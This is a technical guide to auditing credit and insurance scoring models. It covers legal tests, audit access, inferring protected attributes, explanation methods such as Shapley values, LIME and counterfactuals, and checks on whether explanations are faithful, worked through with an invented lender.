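| Does the bank understand and control the model? (SR 26-2, not binding) | Validation file, monitoring reports, independent challenge | Partly. They are one check on the design. |
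| Does the lender draw strongly on the score? (GDPR Article 22) | Final decisions set against scores, records of human review | No. |
| Has the person received a meaningful explanation? (GDPR Article 15, AI Act Article 86) | The text sent to the person, checked against the model | Yes, if it is faithful and a lay reader can follow it. |
| Is each input necessary? (GDPR Article 5) | Accuracy with and without the input, less intrusive substitutes | Partly. Low influence counts against an input, but high influence does not prove need. |
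| Do price differences reflect expected losses? (state insurance law) | Claims and expense data | No. They show what drives the price, not whether the risk justifies it. |
| Does a group's worse outcome exceed what the risk supports? (Colorado SB21-169) | Prices, claims, estimated group membership | No. They can only identify the inputs to examine. |

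## Getting access, data and protected attributes

Most of the tests in the table above require the model that made the decisions, the applicants' files, and a record of each applicant's protected attributes. Lenders and insurers can usually supply the first two if they choose to. The third often does not exist, because US law forbids most lenders from asking applicants about these attributes.

### The system that made the decisions

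The auditor needs the version of the model that made the decisions under audit. A lender may have other versions in development or validation, and it may have retrained the model in use since the audit period. Documentation is no substitute for the model itself, because the same training data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on settings and random starting values (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

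The cut-off matters as much as the formula. If the invented lender raised its cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65, an explanation of the score would look the same, but nobody with clinic payments would get a loan. Approval rates would fall to 79.2% for group A and 42.5% for group B, and the approval-rate ratio would drop from 0.72 to 0.54.

Staff may also overrule the model. If loan officers reversed a quarter of the refusals in group A and none in group B, the ratio would fall to 0.69, and no explanation of the model would show why. The auditor should therefore ask for a log of the model version, inputs, score, cut-off, model decision and final decision for every application.

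With that log, the auditor can run old files through the model and compare the new scores with the logged ones. A mismatch points to a different version, a change in data processing or an undocumented step. If the lender could not have edited the log, this replay also guards against deception, which is hard to detect from the model's answers alone. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to spot when a company answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors that saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Adding the raw score and the model's internal layers raised the average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69. The models tested were small neural networks with five inputs, so the improvement may be larger or smaller for a credit model.

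The log must include refused applicants. A loan book is easier to get, but it contains only people the lender approved. At the invented lender, 18% of applicants have clinic payments but only 9% of borrowers do, and all of those borrowers have a good income and a clean record. An auditor working from the loan book could not compute an approval rate, and would get the impression that people with clinic payments are rare and unusually good customers. The choice of sample also affects Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by comparison with a reference population.

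### Three levels of access

The lowest level is query access, often called black-box access, in which the auditor submits files and receives a decision and possibly a score. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) points out that richer outputs can change which disparity the auditor is measuring. The invented lender's two groups differ by 0.12 in average score and by 23 percentage points in approval rate, and an auditor cannot substitute one figure for the other.

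At the next level the auditor gets the model itself, and at the highest level the training data too.

| Access | Tests it permits | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Approval-rate ratio, test files that differ in one item, searches for counterfactual explanations, estimated Shapley values | Guarantees about applicants whom the auditor did not try |
| The model itself | All of these without a query limit, exact Shapley values for some model types, abductive explanations (minimal sets of facts that guarantee a decision whatever the other inputs are), proofs that a decision does or does not reveal a private fact | The effect of retraining, and whose records the firm trained on |
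| The model and its training data | All of these, plus retraining without a given input, building less discriminatory alternatives, checking how well the data represent each group, and checking membership inference attacks against the true list | The firm's motives and what staff do with the score |

Tests of calibration and true-positive rates also need repayment records, whatever the level of access.

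Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least query access, because it produces evidence about the exact model in use, protects trade secrets, and allows the same test to be used after the firm changes its model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors also need the model's internals to interpret it thoroughly, and documents and code to examine how the firm developed it.

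The most useful kind of access depends on what the auditor needs to know. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating model was large enough to use the extra data. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a group gap is a difference between average outputs, and queries already reveal outputs. An auditor who wants to measure a gap should therefore negotiate first for more applicant files and more queries, while one who needs guarantees about the decision rule, or who distrusts the answers to queries, should negotiate for the model itself.

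Models bought from vendors usually come with the least access. Black and colleagues note that fair lending law covers firms that extend credit but not vendors of credit scores, so the lender is responsible for a model it may be unable to inspect. The lender can use its contract to require the vendor to announce new versions and score test files. But a vendor that computes scores from a credit bureau's records may not accept invented files, in which case the auditor can't change one item at a time to see how the score changes. The auditor can still compare logged scores across groups and treat the score as one input to the lender's own model.

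Auditors can also train a copy of the model. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated auditors who had no access to a model's outputs but knew its type and settings. In one of their two cases, the auditors needed about 160% more data to get reliable results. A copy is also a different model from the one that made the decisions, so its explanations are weak evidence about any particular refusal.

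### How many applicants

Suppose the auditor draws *n* applicants at random from each of the invented lender's groups. The 95% margin of error on the approval gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.834 \times 0.166}{n} + \frac{0.600 \times 0.400}{n}}$$

This comes to about 6 percentage points with 400 applicants per group and 17 points with 50. If the sample happened to match the true rates, the auditor would report these ranges:

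| Applicants per group | Approval gap | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 17 to 29 points | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 6 to 40 points | 0.56 to 0.93 |

Both samples are large enough to establish that a gap exists. Only the larger one places the ratio below 0.8, and only just.

Drawing equal numbers from each group makes good use of a limited budget. A simple random sample of 800 applicants would include about 160 from group B, with a margin of error of 8 points. But the auditor must know people's groups before drawing an equal sample, and must weight the results by the groups' actual shares, 80% and 20%, to describe the whole applicant pool. A complete log removes sampling error for past decisions, but not for predictions about future applicants.

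Small samples can reverse the apparent gap between groups. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and public health insurance coverage. When the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a gap in the opposite direction. Removing unimportant inputs from the files did little harm, but removing a single important one could mislead the auditor.

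Firms often cite privacy when they refuse to share individual files. They can instead release tables that count decisions and outcomes by group, using differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals. Zaccour and colleagues found that such tables stayed reliable under strong privacy protection when they covered more than 5,000 people. They also describe how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used tables alone to assess a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination. An auditor can calculate an approval-rate ratio from tables but can't use them to explain an individual decision.

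### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people is the best way to get protected attributes where the law allows it. US mortgage lenders must collect race and sex, although applicants may decline to answer. For most other credit, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes an exception for self-tests, in which a lender asks only to check its own compliance and tells applicants that answering is voluntary. Lenders rarely use it, perhaps because they fear creating evidence against themselves. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, so a lender planning a self-test should check the current text.

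In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, so an auditor needs an exception, such as the one in the AI Act for detecting bias. Article 9 does not list sex or age. Estimating ethnicity from a name probably doesn't avoid the restriction, because Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly.

A firm that holds demographic data should keep it away from the people who build the model. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that US lenders typically give real or estimated demographic data to a separate compliance team.

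The second method is to match applicants to records that already contain the attribute. For a 2007 study, the Federal Reserve joined a national sample of credit records to Social Security data. Kumar and colleagues cite this as a rare case that took substantial government resources. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) list researchers who have linked bank accounts to voter files and credit scores to mortgage data. Cost, restrictions on data use and privacy law prevent many auditors from doing this. Commercial demographic databases are easier to obtain, but may not be adequate for the analysis. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models: The Available Data Do Not Meet Analytical Requirements* (2021) compared one such database with estimates for about half of the US credit population.

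The third method is inference. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race from a person's surname *s* and home area *a*, using census tables:

$$P(r \mid s, a) \propto P(r \mid s) \times P(a \mid r)$$

Suppose that 30% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are (0.3 × 4) to 0.7, or a probability of 63%. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group. This assumption fails when, for example, relatives live near each other.

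The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) describes BISG as more accurate than using a name or an address alone, and the agency used it in a series of car-loan cases. Colorado's draft insurance testing rules and New York's insurance circular letter also anticipate the use of inferred attributes, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). By contrast, New York City's law on hiring algorithms bars inferred data from its mandatory bias audits.

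BISG cannot be used to infer disability, because surname and address barely predict it. The hypothetical lender's auditor would need a voluntary survey or matched records to get that information.

### What wrong labels do to the result

*STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025) tested BISG on 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina who had reported their own race. BISG assigned a race to 89.6% of them and was right for 82.3% of those. Among the non-White voters it scored, it labelled 28.0% as White. Chalavadi and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they developed a rival method, for which they report a corresponding rate of 17.8%.

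An accuracy of 80% sounds good enough for comparing averages, but the invented lender shows otherwise. Take 400 people from each group and suppose that the labels are wrong for 80 people on each side. One in five people in each labelled group then really belongs to the other. If the errors are unrelated to the loan decision, the mislabelled people have the approval rate of their true group:

$$\text{Labelled A: } 0.8 \times 83.4 + 0.2 \times 60.0 = 78.7\%$$

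$$\text{Labelled B: } 0.8 \times 60.0 + 0.2 \times 83.4 = 64.7\%$$

The measured ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.82, and the model appears to pass the 0.8 line. Nobody's decision has changed.

The distortion is worse in the lender's full applicant pool, where only 20% belong to group B. If the labels are again wrong for one in five members of each true group, half of the people labelled B belong to group A, and the measured ratio is 0.87. A larger sample would reduce the random error in this ratio but not the distortion from wrong labels.

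An auditor who knows the error rates can easily correct for them. In the balanced sample, dividing the measured gap of 14.0 points by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 recovers the true gap of 23.4. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the decision. BISG's errors often are related to it, because the method tends to label minority members in affluent areas as White, and affluent people get more loans. If the lender had approved all 80 group B members who were labelled A, the measured ratio would be 0.65, which overstates the disparity.

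Tests on real data have found that methods for inferring race can understate or overstate racial gaps. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by 43%. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared how methods measured racial gaps in the use of fintech lenders, using 267,212 pandemic relief loans to small businesses whose borrowers had reported their race. Some methods overstated the gaps and others understated them, and BISG reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

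Part of the error comes from how analysts use the probabilities. Many assign each person to the most likely group, or count someone with a 63% probability of being Black as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a White one. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) tested such shortcuts on 54,248 Los Angeles mortgage applications, where the true Black-White approval ratio was 0.87. All of them made the ratio look closer to equal, and fractional counting had a typical error of 0.106. Regressing approvals on the race probabilities, with starting proportions adjusted for applicants' incomes, cut the error to 0.022.

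The regression assumes that surname and address are related to approval only through race. Fisher and colleagues had to generate the surnames artificially, so the assumption held for surnames by design. In a separate simulation, they let the area where people lived affect approval directly. When that effect reached about 30 percentage points, the regression did worse than the shortcuts.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan et al., 2023) proposes a method, BIRDiE, that relaxes the assumption. BIRDiE allows approval to depend on address but assumes that, among people of the same race and area, it does not depend on surname. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that BIRDiE came within a few points of the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers but did worse for gaps involving Asian borrowers. They suggest that Asian surnames also indicate country of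 origin, which is associated with large economic differences.

A lender that also makes mortgages can test these methods on its own mortgage applicants, whose race it has on file, before using one on its credit-card applicants. Mortgage applicants tend to be better off than the general population, so the method's error rates may be different for credit-card applicants. The auditor should therefore report the ratio under several plausible error rates.

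## Computing explanations and finding the dominant variables

Once the auditor has the model and the applicants' files, computing an explanation often takes minutes. Choosing one that answers the legal question is harder, because correct explanations of the same decision can answer different questions. For example, the invented lender refuses an applicant who scores 0.40 and has a low income, a clean payment record and regular clinic payments (*I* = 0, *H* = 1, *Z* = 1). One method shows that the clinic payments lowered this score by 0.205, another shows that a higher income would have led to approval, and a third shows that the clean record made no difference.

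### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into the explanation method SHAP. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference population.

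The calculation starts from that average, as if the auditor knew nothing about the applicant. The auditor then reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, fills in those still hidden with values from the reference population, and notes how far the average score moves at each step. Repeating this for every possible order and averaging the movements gives each input's Shapley value:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

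Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the average score when the auditor reveals only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $j$.

The invented lender's formula simply adds up its inputs, so the order makes no difference. Each contribution is the input's weight times the applicant's distance from the average. Among all applicants, 58% have a good income, 70% have a clean record and 18% have clinic payments:

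| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.58 + 0.15 × 0.70 − 0.25 × 0.18 | 0.676 |
| Income | 0.20 × (0 − 0.58) | −0.116 |
| Payment record | 0.15 × (1 − 0.70) | +0.045 |
| Clinic payments | −0.25 × (1 − 0.18) | −0.205 |
| Applicant's score | sum of the above | 0.400 |

For an additive scorecard like this one, each input's contribution is the shortfall described in the Regulation B commentary with the sign reversed. Shapley values extend that calculation to models that do not assign points to each input separately.

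The order in which inputs are revealed matters when they interact, as they do in the lender's final decision. Suppose the auditor explains the chance of approval instead of the score. If clinic payments are revealed first, they lower that chance from 79% to 41%. If they are revealed last, they lower it from 82% to zero. Averaged over all orders, clinic payments contribute −55 percentage points, income −35 and the payment record +11, which together lower the chance from 79% to zero. An auditor should therefore state which output the explanation covers.

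Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive explanation that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not shrink if the model changes so that the input has more effect. The theorem assumes that the reference population and the rule for filling in hidden inputs are already fixed, so an auditor can't use it to choose them.

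### Choosing the reference population

The refused applicant's contributions look quite different against other reference populations:

| Reference population | Average score | Income | Payment record | Clinic payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.676 | −0.116 | +0.045 | −0.205 |
| Applicants who scored exactly 0.60 | 0.600 | −0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicants who scored 0.60 or 0.65 | 0.639 | −0.045 | 0 | −0.194 |
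| Applicants without a disability | 0.700 | −0.120 | +0.045 | −0.225 |
| Applicants with a disability | 0.580 | −0.100 | +0.045 | −0.125 |

Against applicants who scored exactly 0.60, clinic payments drop out of the explanation, as they did in the earlier example of a refusal notice.

The choice of reference population also has a large effect in more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files and explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed. Using the 50 that the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant, instead of 50 drawn at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the comparison applicants fixed, changed it for about 7%.

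One of their applicants had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When this applicant was compared with the random group, the delinquency was the main reason and credit use hardly mattered. The similar applicants had all paid late too, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason in that comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

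In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) developed a version of Shapley decomposition for refusal notices at Wells Fargo, a US bank. Their method compares the refused applicant with a single approved file, real or constructed, and lenders can reasonably choose this file in several ways. They report that lenders commonly build it from the best or nearly the best value of each input, and suggest that medians would be more reasonable. Lenders can also use the approved file closest to the applicant's own.

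Regulation B narrows the choice for a refusal notice. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two comparison groups and also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those from either one. The auditor can test for similarity by running the lender's method and both official comparisons on a sample of refusals and counting how often the reasons agree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons and found that the purpose and form of the notice justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open.

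Testing for discrimination requires a different comparison. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends comparing people with the better-treated group, because the question is whether a member of that group would have got a different result. Half of applicants with a disability have clinic payments, so comparing the refused applicant with other applicants with a disability makes the deduction look smaller, as the last two rows of the table show.

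### Filling in hidden inputs

When inputs are correlated, the result also depends on how the auditor fills in the hidden ones. Marginal filling draws them from the whole reference population, regardless of the revealed values. Conditional filling draws them only from reference applicants who share the revealed values. Income and clinic payments are weakly related at the invented lender, so conditional filling barely changes the result, giving income −0.114 and clinic payments −0.207.

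The two filling methods differ more when the correlation is stronger. Suppose the file also contains a flag for medical spending, which is 1 exactly when *Z* is 1, and the lender's formula ignores it. Marginal filling gives the flag a contribution of zero. Under conditional filling, revealing the flag also reveals *Z*, so the two split the contribution, at about −0.104 each. A refusal notice based on the conditional result would list a factor that the lender never scored, which Regulation B does not allow.

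*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, recommends marginal filling for refusal notices. Conditional filling is more useful when the auditor wants to know what information an input carries, for example when looking for proxies.

Marginal filling can create files that no applicant could have. A file might combine one person's card balance and limit with another person's utilisation, which is the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as a single block and replacing them together. Their method doesn't check whether combinations across blocks are plausible.

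Software may make these choices without the auditor's knowledge. A common version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision trees, handles a hidden input by following both branches of any split on that input and weighting each branch by the share of training records that followed it. The training data then serve as the reference population, even if the auditor wanted to use recent applicants.

### What exact Shapley values cost

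A model with $M$ inputs has $2^M$ subsets to evaluate. With one comparison applicant, three inputs require 8 model runs and 20 inputs require about a million. Sudjianto and Burakov grouped their inputs into six blocks, which required 64 runs per comparison applicant, or 3,200 for each refusal. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every model as inputs are added.

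TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values without evaluating every subset of inputs, and takes milliseconds per applicant on a typical boosted-tree credit model. For other models, Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. The credit-scoring chapter suggests about 2,000 samples per applicant for 25 inputs and at least 10,000 for 100 inputs.

### Local surrogate models

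LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a decision by fitting a simple formula that imitates the model near one applicant. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and reports the regression coefficients as the explanation.

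The auditor has to decide how similar a file must be to the applicant's to count in the explanation. Suppose LIME explains the invented lender's decision, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, for the same refused applicant. With a very narrow neighbourhood, only files that differ from the applicant's in one input count. Changing income or clinic payments reverses the refusal and changing the payment record doesn't, so the coefficients are +1 for *I*, 0 for *H* and −1 for *Z*. If all eight possible files count equally, the coefficients are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Widening the neighbourhood therefore changes the payment record from irrelevant to as important as income and clinic payments.

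LIME's simple formula can also fit the model poorly. The credit-scoring chapter gives an example from a model trained on Taiwanese credit-card data, where the formula for one customer captured only 8% of the variation in the model's outputs near that customer. The chapter treats anything below 30% as a warning. Nair and colleagues say LIME is unsuitable for refusal notices when the refused applicant is far from the approved one used for comparison, because a formula that fits near one may not fit near the other.

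Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights can break the conditions that Shapley values meet, and that one set of weights, which Kernel SHAP uses, makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. An auditor who can compute Shapley values has little reason to rely on LIME except as a cross-check. If the two methods disagree about the main reasons, the auditor should find out why before using either.

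### Partial dependence

Partial dependence describes the model's average behaviour over many applicants. The auditor sets one input to the same value in every file, leaves everything else alone, runs the model and averages the outputs:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_j = v,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

Here $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for applicant $i$'s other inputs. Repeating this for different values of $v$ gives a curve.

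The invented lender approves 78.7% of applicants overall. It would approve 40.6% if every file showed clinic payments and 87.4% if none did. This difference of 46.8 percentage points is larger than the differences for the payment record (43.6 points) and income (37.2 points).

An average can hide opposite effects. If an input raised scores for young applicants and lowered them for older ones, the average curve could be flat. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws one line per applicant, would show both effects.

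Partial dependence also creates impossible files when inputs are correlated. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce this problem by making only small changes to the files of people whose values are already close to the value being studied, then adding up the effects. For the Taiwanese card customers, the ALE curve for the credit limit was flatter than the partial dependence curve because part of the apparent effect came from combinations of limits and bills that rarely occur.

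### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, meaning a small change that would have reversed the decision, software commonly searches for the file $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big[f(x') - y'\big]^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures the distance from the applicant's real file, and $\lambda$ determines how much reaching the desired output counts compared with staying close.

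An auditor can try only three single changes to the refused applicant's file. Raising the income gives a score of 0.60 and removing the clinic payments gives 0.65, and both lead to approval. Worsening the payment record gives 0.25 and refusal. The first two changes are therefore counterfactual explanations. Which of them is smaller depends on how the auditor compares a rise in income with an end to medical spending, and choosing $d$ requires that judgement.

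Both also describe the decision accurately, but only the first could be useful advice. A letter suggesting that the applicant stop paying a clinic would be harmful, and it would show that the lender had counted medical payments against them. The income advice leaves no margin, since 0.60 is exactly the cut-off. If the lender raised the cut-off slightly, the applicant could follow the advice and still be refused.

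Search software can return absurd suggestions. The credit-scoring chapter describes a search for three ways to reverse a prediction of default. One was to raise the customer's credit limit from 30,000 to almost 85,000 Taiwan dollars, which is the bank's decision. Another was for the customer to have paid 514,591 in one month instead of 1,500, on a bill of 27,705. An auditor can rule out such answers by specifying in advance which inputs may change and by how much.

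Counterfactual files are also useful when the auditor picks the change, as in the payee test for the US rule on medical information.

### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the applicant's facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, write the condition as

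$$\forall x' \in X:\quad E \subseteq x' \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta(x') = d$$

$X$ is the set of all possible applicants, $\Delta$ is the decision rule and $d$ is the decision to be explained. In words, every possible applicant who shares the facts in $E$ gets decision $d$. $E$ is minimal if removing any fact from it would break this guarantee.

Sonna and Grastien find such a set by starting with all the applicant's facts and trying to drop them one by one. For the refused applicant, the search goes as follows:

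1. Drop *I* = 0. An applicant with a good income, a clean record and clinic payments gets 0.60 and approval, so *I* = 0 has to stay.
2. Drop *H* = 1. With *I* = 0 and *Z* = 1, the highest possible score is 0.40, so every such applicant gets a refusal and *H* = 1 can go.
3. Drop *Z* = 1. An applicant with a low income, a clean record and no clinic payments gets 0.65 and approval, so *Z* = 1 has to stay.

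The result is *I* = 0 with *Z* = 1, the only abductive explanation for this refusal. Other applicants have several. For someone with a low income, a late payment and clinic payments, any two of those facts are enough for a refusal, so the order in which the auditor tries to drop them determines which pair remains.

Each step requires searching for a counterexample, an applicant who shares the remaining facts but gets the opposite decision. This is easy by hand for the invented lender, which has only eight possible files, but a model with fifty yes-or-no inputs has about a thousand trillion. For a model that large, the auditor translates the model into logical or arithmetic constraints and gives them to a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Sampling applicants can't provide that proof, though it may find a counterexample.

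The search needs only one solver query per input, but a single query can be very slow for a large model. Sonna and colleagues describe the computation required for large systems as an open research problem. A faster alternative is to find an "anchor", a rule for which, say, 95% of the sampled applicants who match it get the same decision. An anchor can help describe a model, but it cannot support a claim that the model never does something.

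Abductive explanations can show that a decision depended directly on a protected attribute. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who has a job and rents her home. The lender accepts only employed applicants who are male or own property, so it rejects her. The only abductive explanation is that she is not male and does not own property. Sonna and Grastien cite a result that changing the protected attribute alone would reverse a decision exactly when every minimal explanation includes that attribute. Alice's only explanation includes her gender, and she would have got the loan as a man. The invented lender's model shows no such dependence on disability only because disability is not an input.

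### Matching methods to legal questions

| Method | Question it answers | Best legal use | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How far did each input move this score from the reference average? | Choosing the principal reasons for a US refusal notice | $2^M$ model runs per comparison file if exact, much less for decision trees |
| LIME | What simple formula imitates the model near this applicant? | Cross-checking other methods | Often thousands of runs per applicant |
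| Partial dependence | How does the average output change with one input? | Finding a policy to examine for disparate impact, and model validation | Number of applicants times number of values tried |
| Counterfactual explanations | What small change would have reversed the decision? | Explanations under the GDPR, and the US test on medical payments | From one run for a chosen change to thousands for an open search |
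| Abductive explanations | Which facts guaranteed the decision? | Proving that a decision depended directly on a protected attribute, or could have revealed a private fact | One solver query per input, sometimes too slow for large models |

Using two explanation methods can catch mistakes that one would miss. For the refused applicant, the counterfactual and abductive explanations both include clinic payments, so the auditor would see if the lender's notice left them out. The comparison is useful only if the explanations match the model, which the auditor has to test separately.

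### Ranking the inputs

To find the dominant variables, auditors usually average the absolute Shapley values of each variable over many applicants. For the invented lender, the averages are 0.097 for income, 0.074 for clinic payments and 0.063 for the payment record. Income has the largest share, at 42% of the total, but the other two are also substantial.

The order depends on whose outputs the auditor averages, and on which output. Keeping all applicants as the reference population gives these rankings:

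| What the auditor ranks | Income | Clinic payments | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all applicants | 0.097 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Score, refused applicants only | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.089 |
| Approval decision, all applicants | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.185 |

Each input comes first in one of the rankings. The first ranking suits a general review of the model, and the second suits a review of refusals. The third counts only movements that affect who gets a loan, so it is closest to what regulators and applicants care about. Calling income "the most important variable" without saying which ranking was used leaves out information the reader needs.

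In some models, one input dominates much more clearly. In the Taiwanese card model, the latest repayment status had an average absolute contribution of 0.459 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), against 0.161 for the next input, the credit limit. Most of its influence came from the jump between a one-month delay, which contributed 0.05 on average, and a two-month delay, which contributed 1.63.

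Even so, the latest repayment status was not among the top five inputs for the chapter's example of a refused customer, who was one month late. A lender therefore can't use a general ranking to write notices to individual customers.

Correlated inputs can also hide a dominant variable. Suppose the invented lender split the deduction for clinic payments equally between *Z* and the identical medical-spending flag. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but each of the two inputs would average 0.037 and fall to the bottom of the ranking. Treating them as one group restores the 0.074. Auditors should group closely related inputs before ranking them and use the same groups in every audit.

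### What a dominant variable may signal to a manager

If one input has far more influence than the rest, a manager should first check for a data error. Credit files often use special numbers to mark missing or unusable information. In home-equity credit records that Sudjianto and Burakov analysed, the codes −7 and −8 went into the decision trees as ordinary values. If a model relies on such a code, the input's influence may reflect how a data supplier records gaps rather than how people borrow. Plotting the input's contribution at each of its values helps to reveal this. Counting how many people have each value also helps, because a large effect based on a few customers may be an accident of the training data.

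When a variable dominates the model, the lender also depends on whoever supplies it. If the invented lender's income feed failed and its system recorded everyone as having a low income, approvals would fall from 78.7% to 57.4%. If the clinic-payment data disappeared and the system recorded no payments, approvals would rise to 87.4%. The manager should know where the data come from, how quickly anyone would notice a failure, and what the model does when a value is missing.

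Another possibility is that the input has no good justification. An average absolute contribution measures how far an input moves the scores, not whether it makes them more accurate. The usual check is to retrain the model without the input and measure the loss in accuracy. If the loss is tiny, the lender will struggle to argue that the input is necessary under the GDPR or serves a business need under US fair lending law. Related inputs have to be removed together in this test because, as Sudjianto and Burakov show, when two inputs carry the same information, removing only one doesn't reduce accuracy, even if the information is valuable.

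Finally, the input may be a proxy for a protected attribute, but the manager needs group data to establish this. Income ranks first for the invented lender's scores but is a weak proxy for disability. Clinic payments, which rank second, are a much stronger proxy and rank first among refused applicants. They therefore deserve a closer look than income, starting with how much of the gap in approval rates they cause.

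## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

A ranking of inputs or a list of reasons counts as evidence only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what the model does. Explanations can be unfaithful because the software sampled too few cases, because a simple formula fitted the model badly, or because somebody chose settings that don't suit the question. The auditor has to test the explanation against the model, because these faults don't show in the output and a wrong bar chart looks like a right one.

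### Changing inputs and looking at similar applicants

The most direct check is to change the inputs listed in the explanation and see whether the output changes. Consider the applicant whom the invented lender refuses at 0.40, who has a low income, a clean payment record and regular clinic payments. Suppose the explanation lists the income and the clinic payments. It passes the check, because we saw in the search for counterfactual explanations that changing either one reverses the refusal. In a larger model, almost any favourable change moves the score a little, so the auditor should also change randomly chosen inputs and check whether the listed ones have a bigger effect.

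Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that work together. An applicant with a low income, a late payment and clinic payments scores 0.25. No single change gets that applicant a loan, but improving any two of the three inputs does. An auditor who tested only single changes would wrongly conclude that none of the three mattered to the decision.

A second check is to look at other applicants who share the inputs named in the explanation. If those inputs explain the refusal, the lender should have refused most of these applicants too. At the invented lender, 38% of applicants with clinic payments get a loan, so an explanation that names only clinic payments leaves out something important. No applicant with both clinic payments and a low income gets a loan. For the applicant who scored 0.40, "clinic payments" and "clinic payments and low income" both pass the first check, but only the latter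 passes the second.

### Repeating the computation and using a known model

Methods that work from samples, such as Kernel SHAP and LIME, can produce different results on each run. In this applicant's refusal, clinic payments have a larger effect than income on average across all six orders of revealing the inputs, but income has the larger effect in three of those orders. Software that sampled one order would report income as the main reason half the time, and software that averaged four random orders would still do so about 15% of the time.

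The auditor should rerun the computation with new random numbers, count how often the leading reasons change, and enlarge the sample until they rarely change. A stable answer can still be wrong, since an exact calculation with an unsuitable reference population gives the same misleading result every time.

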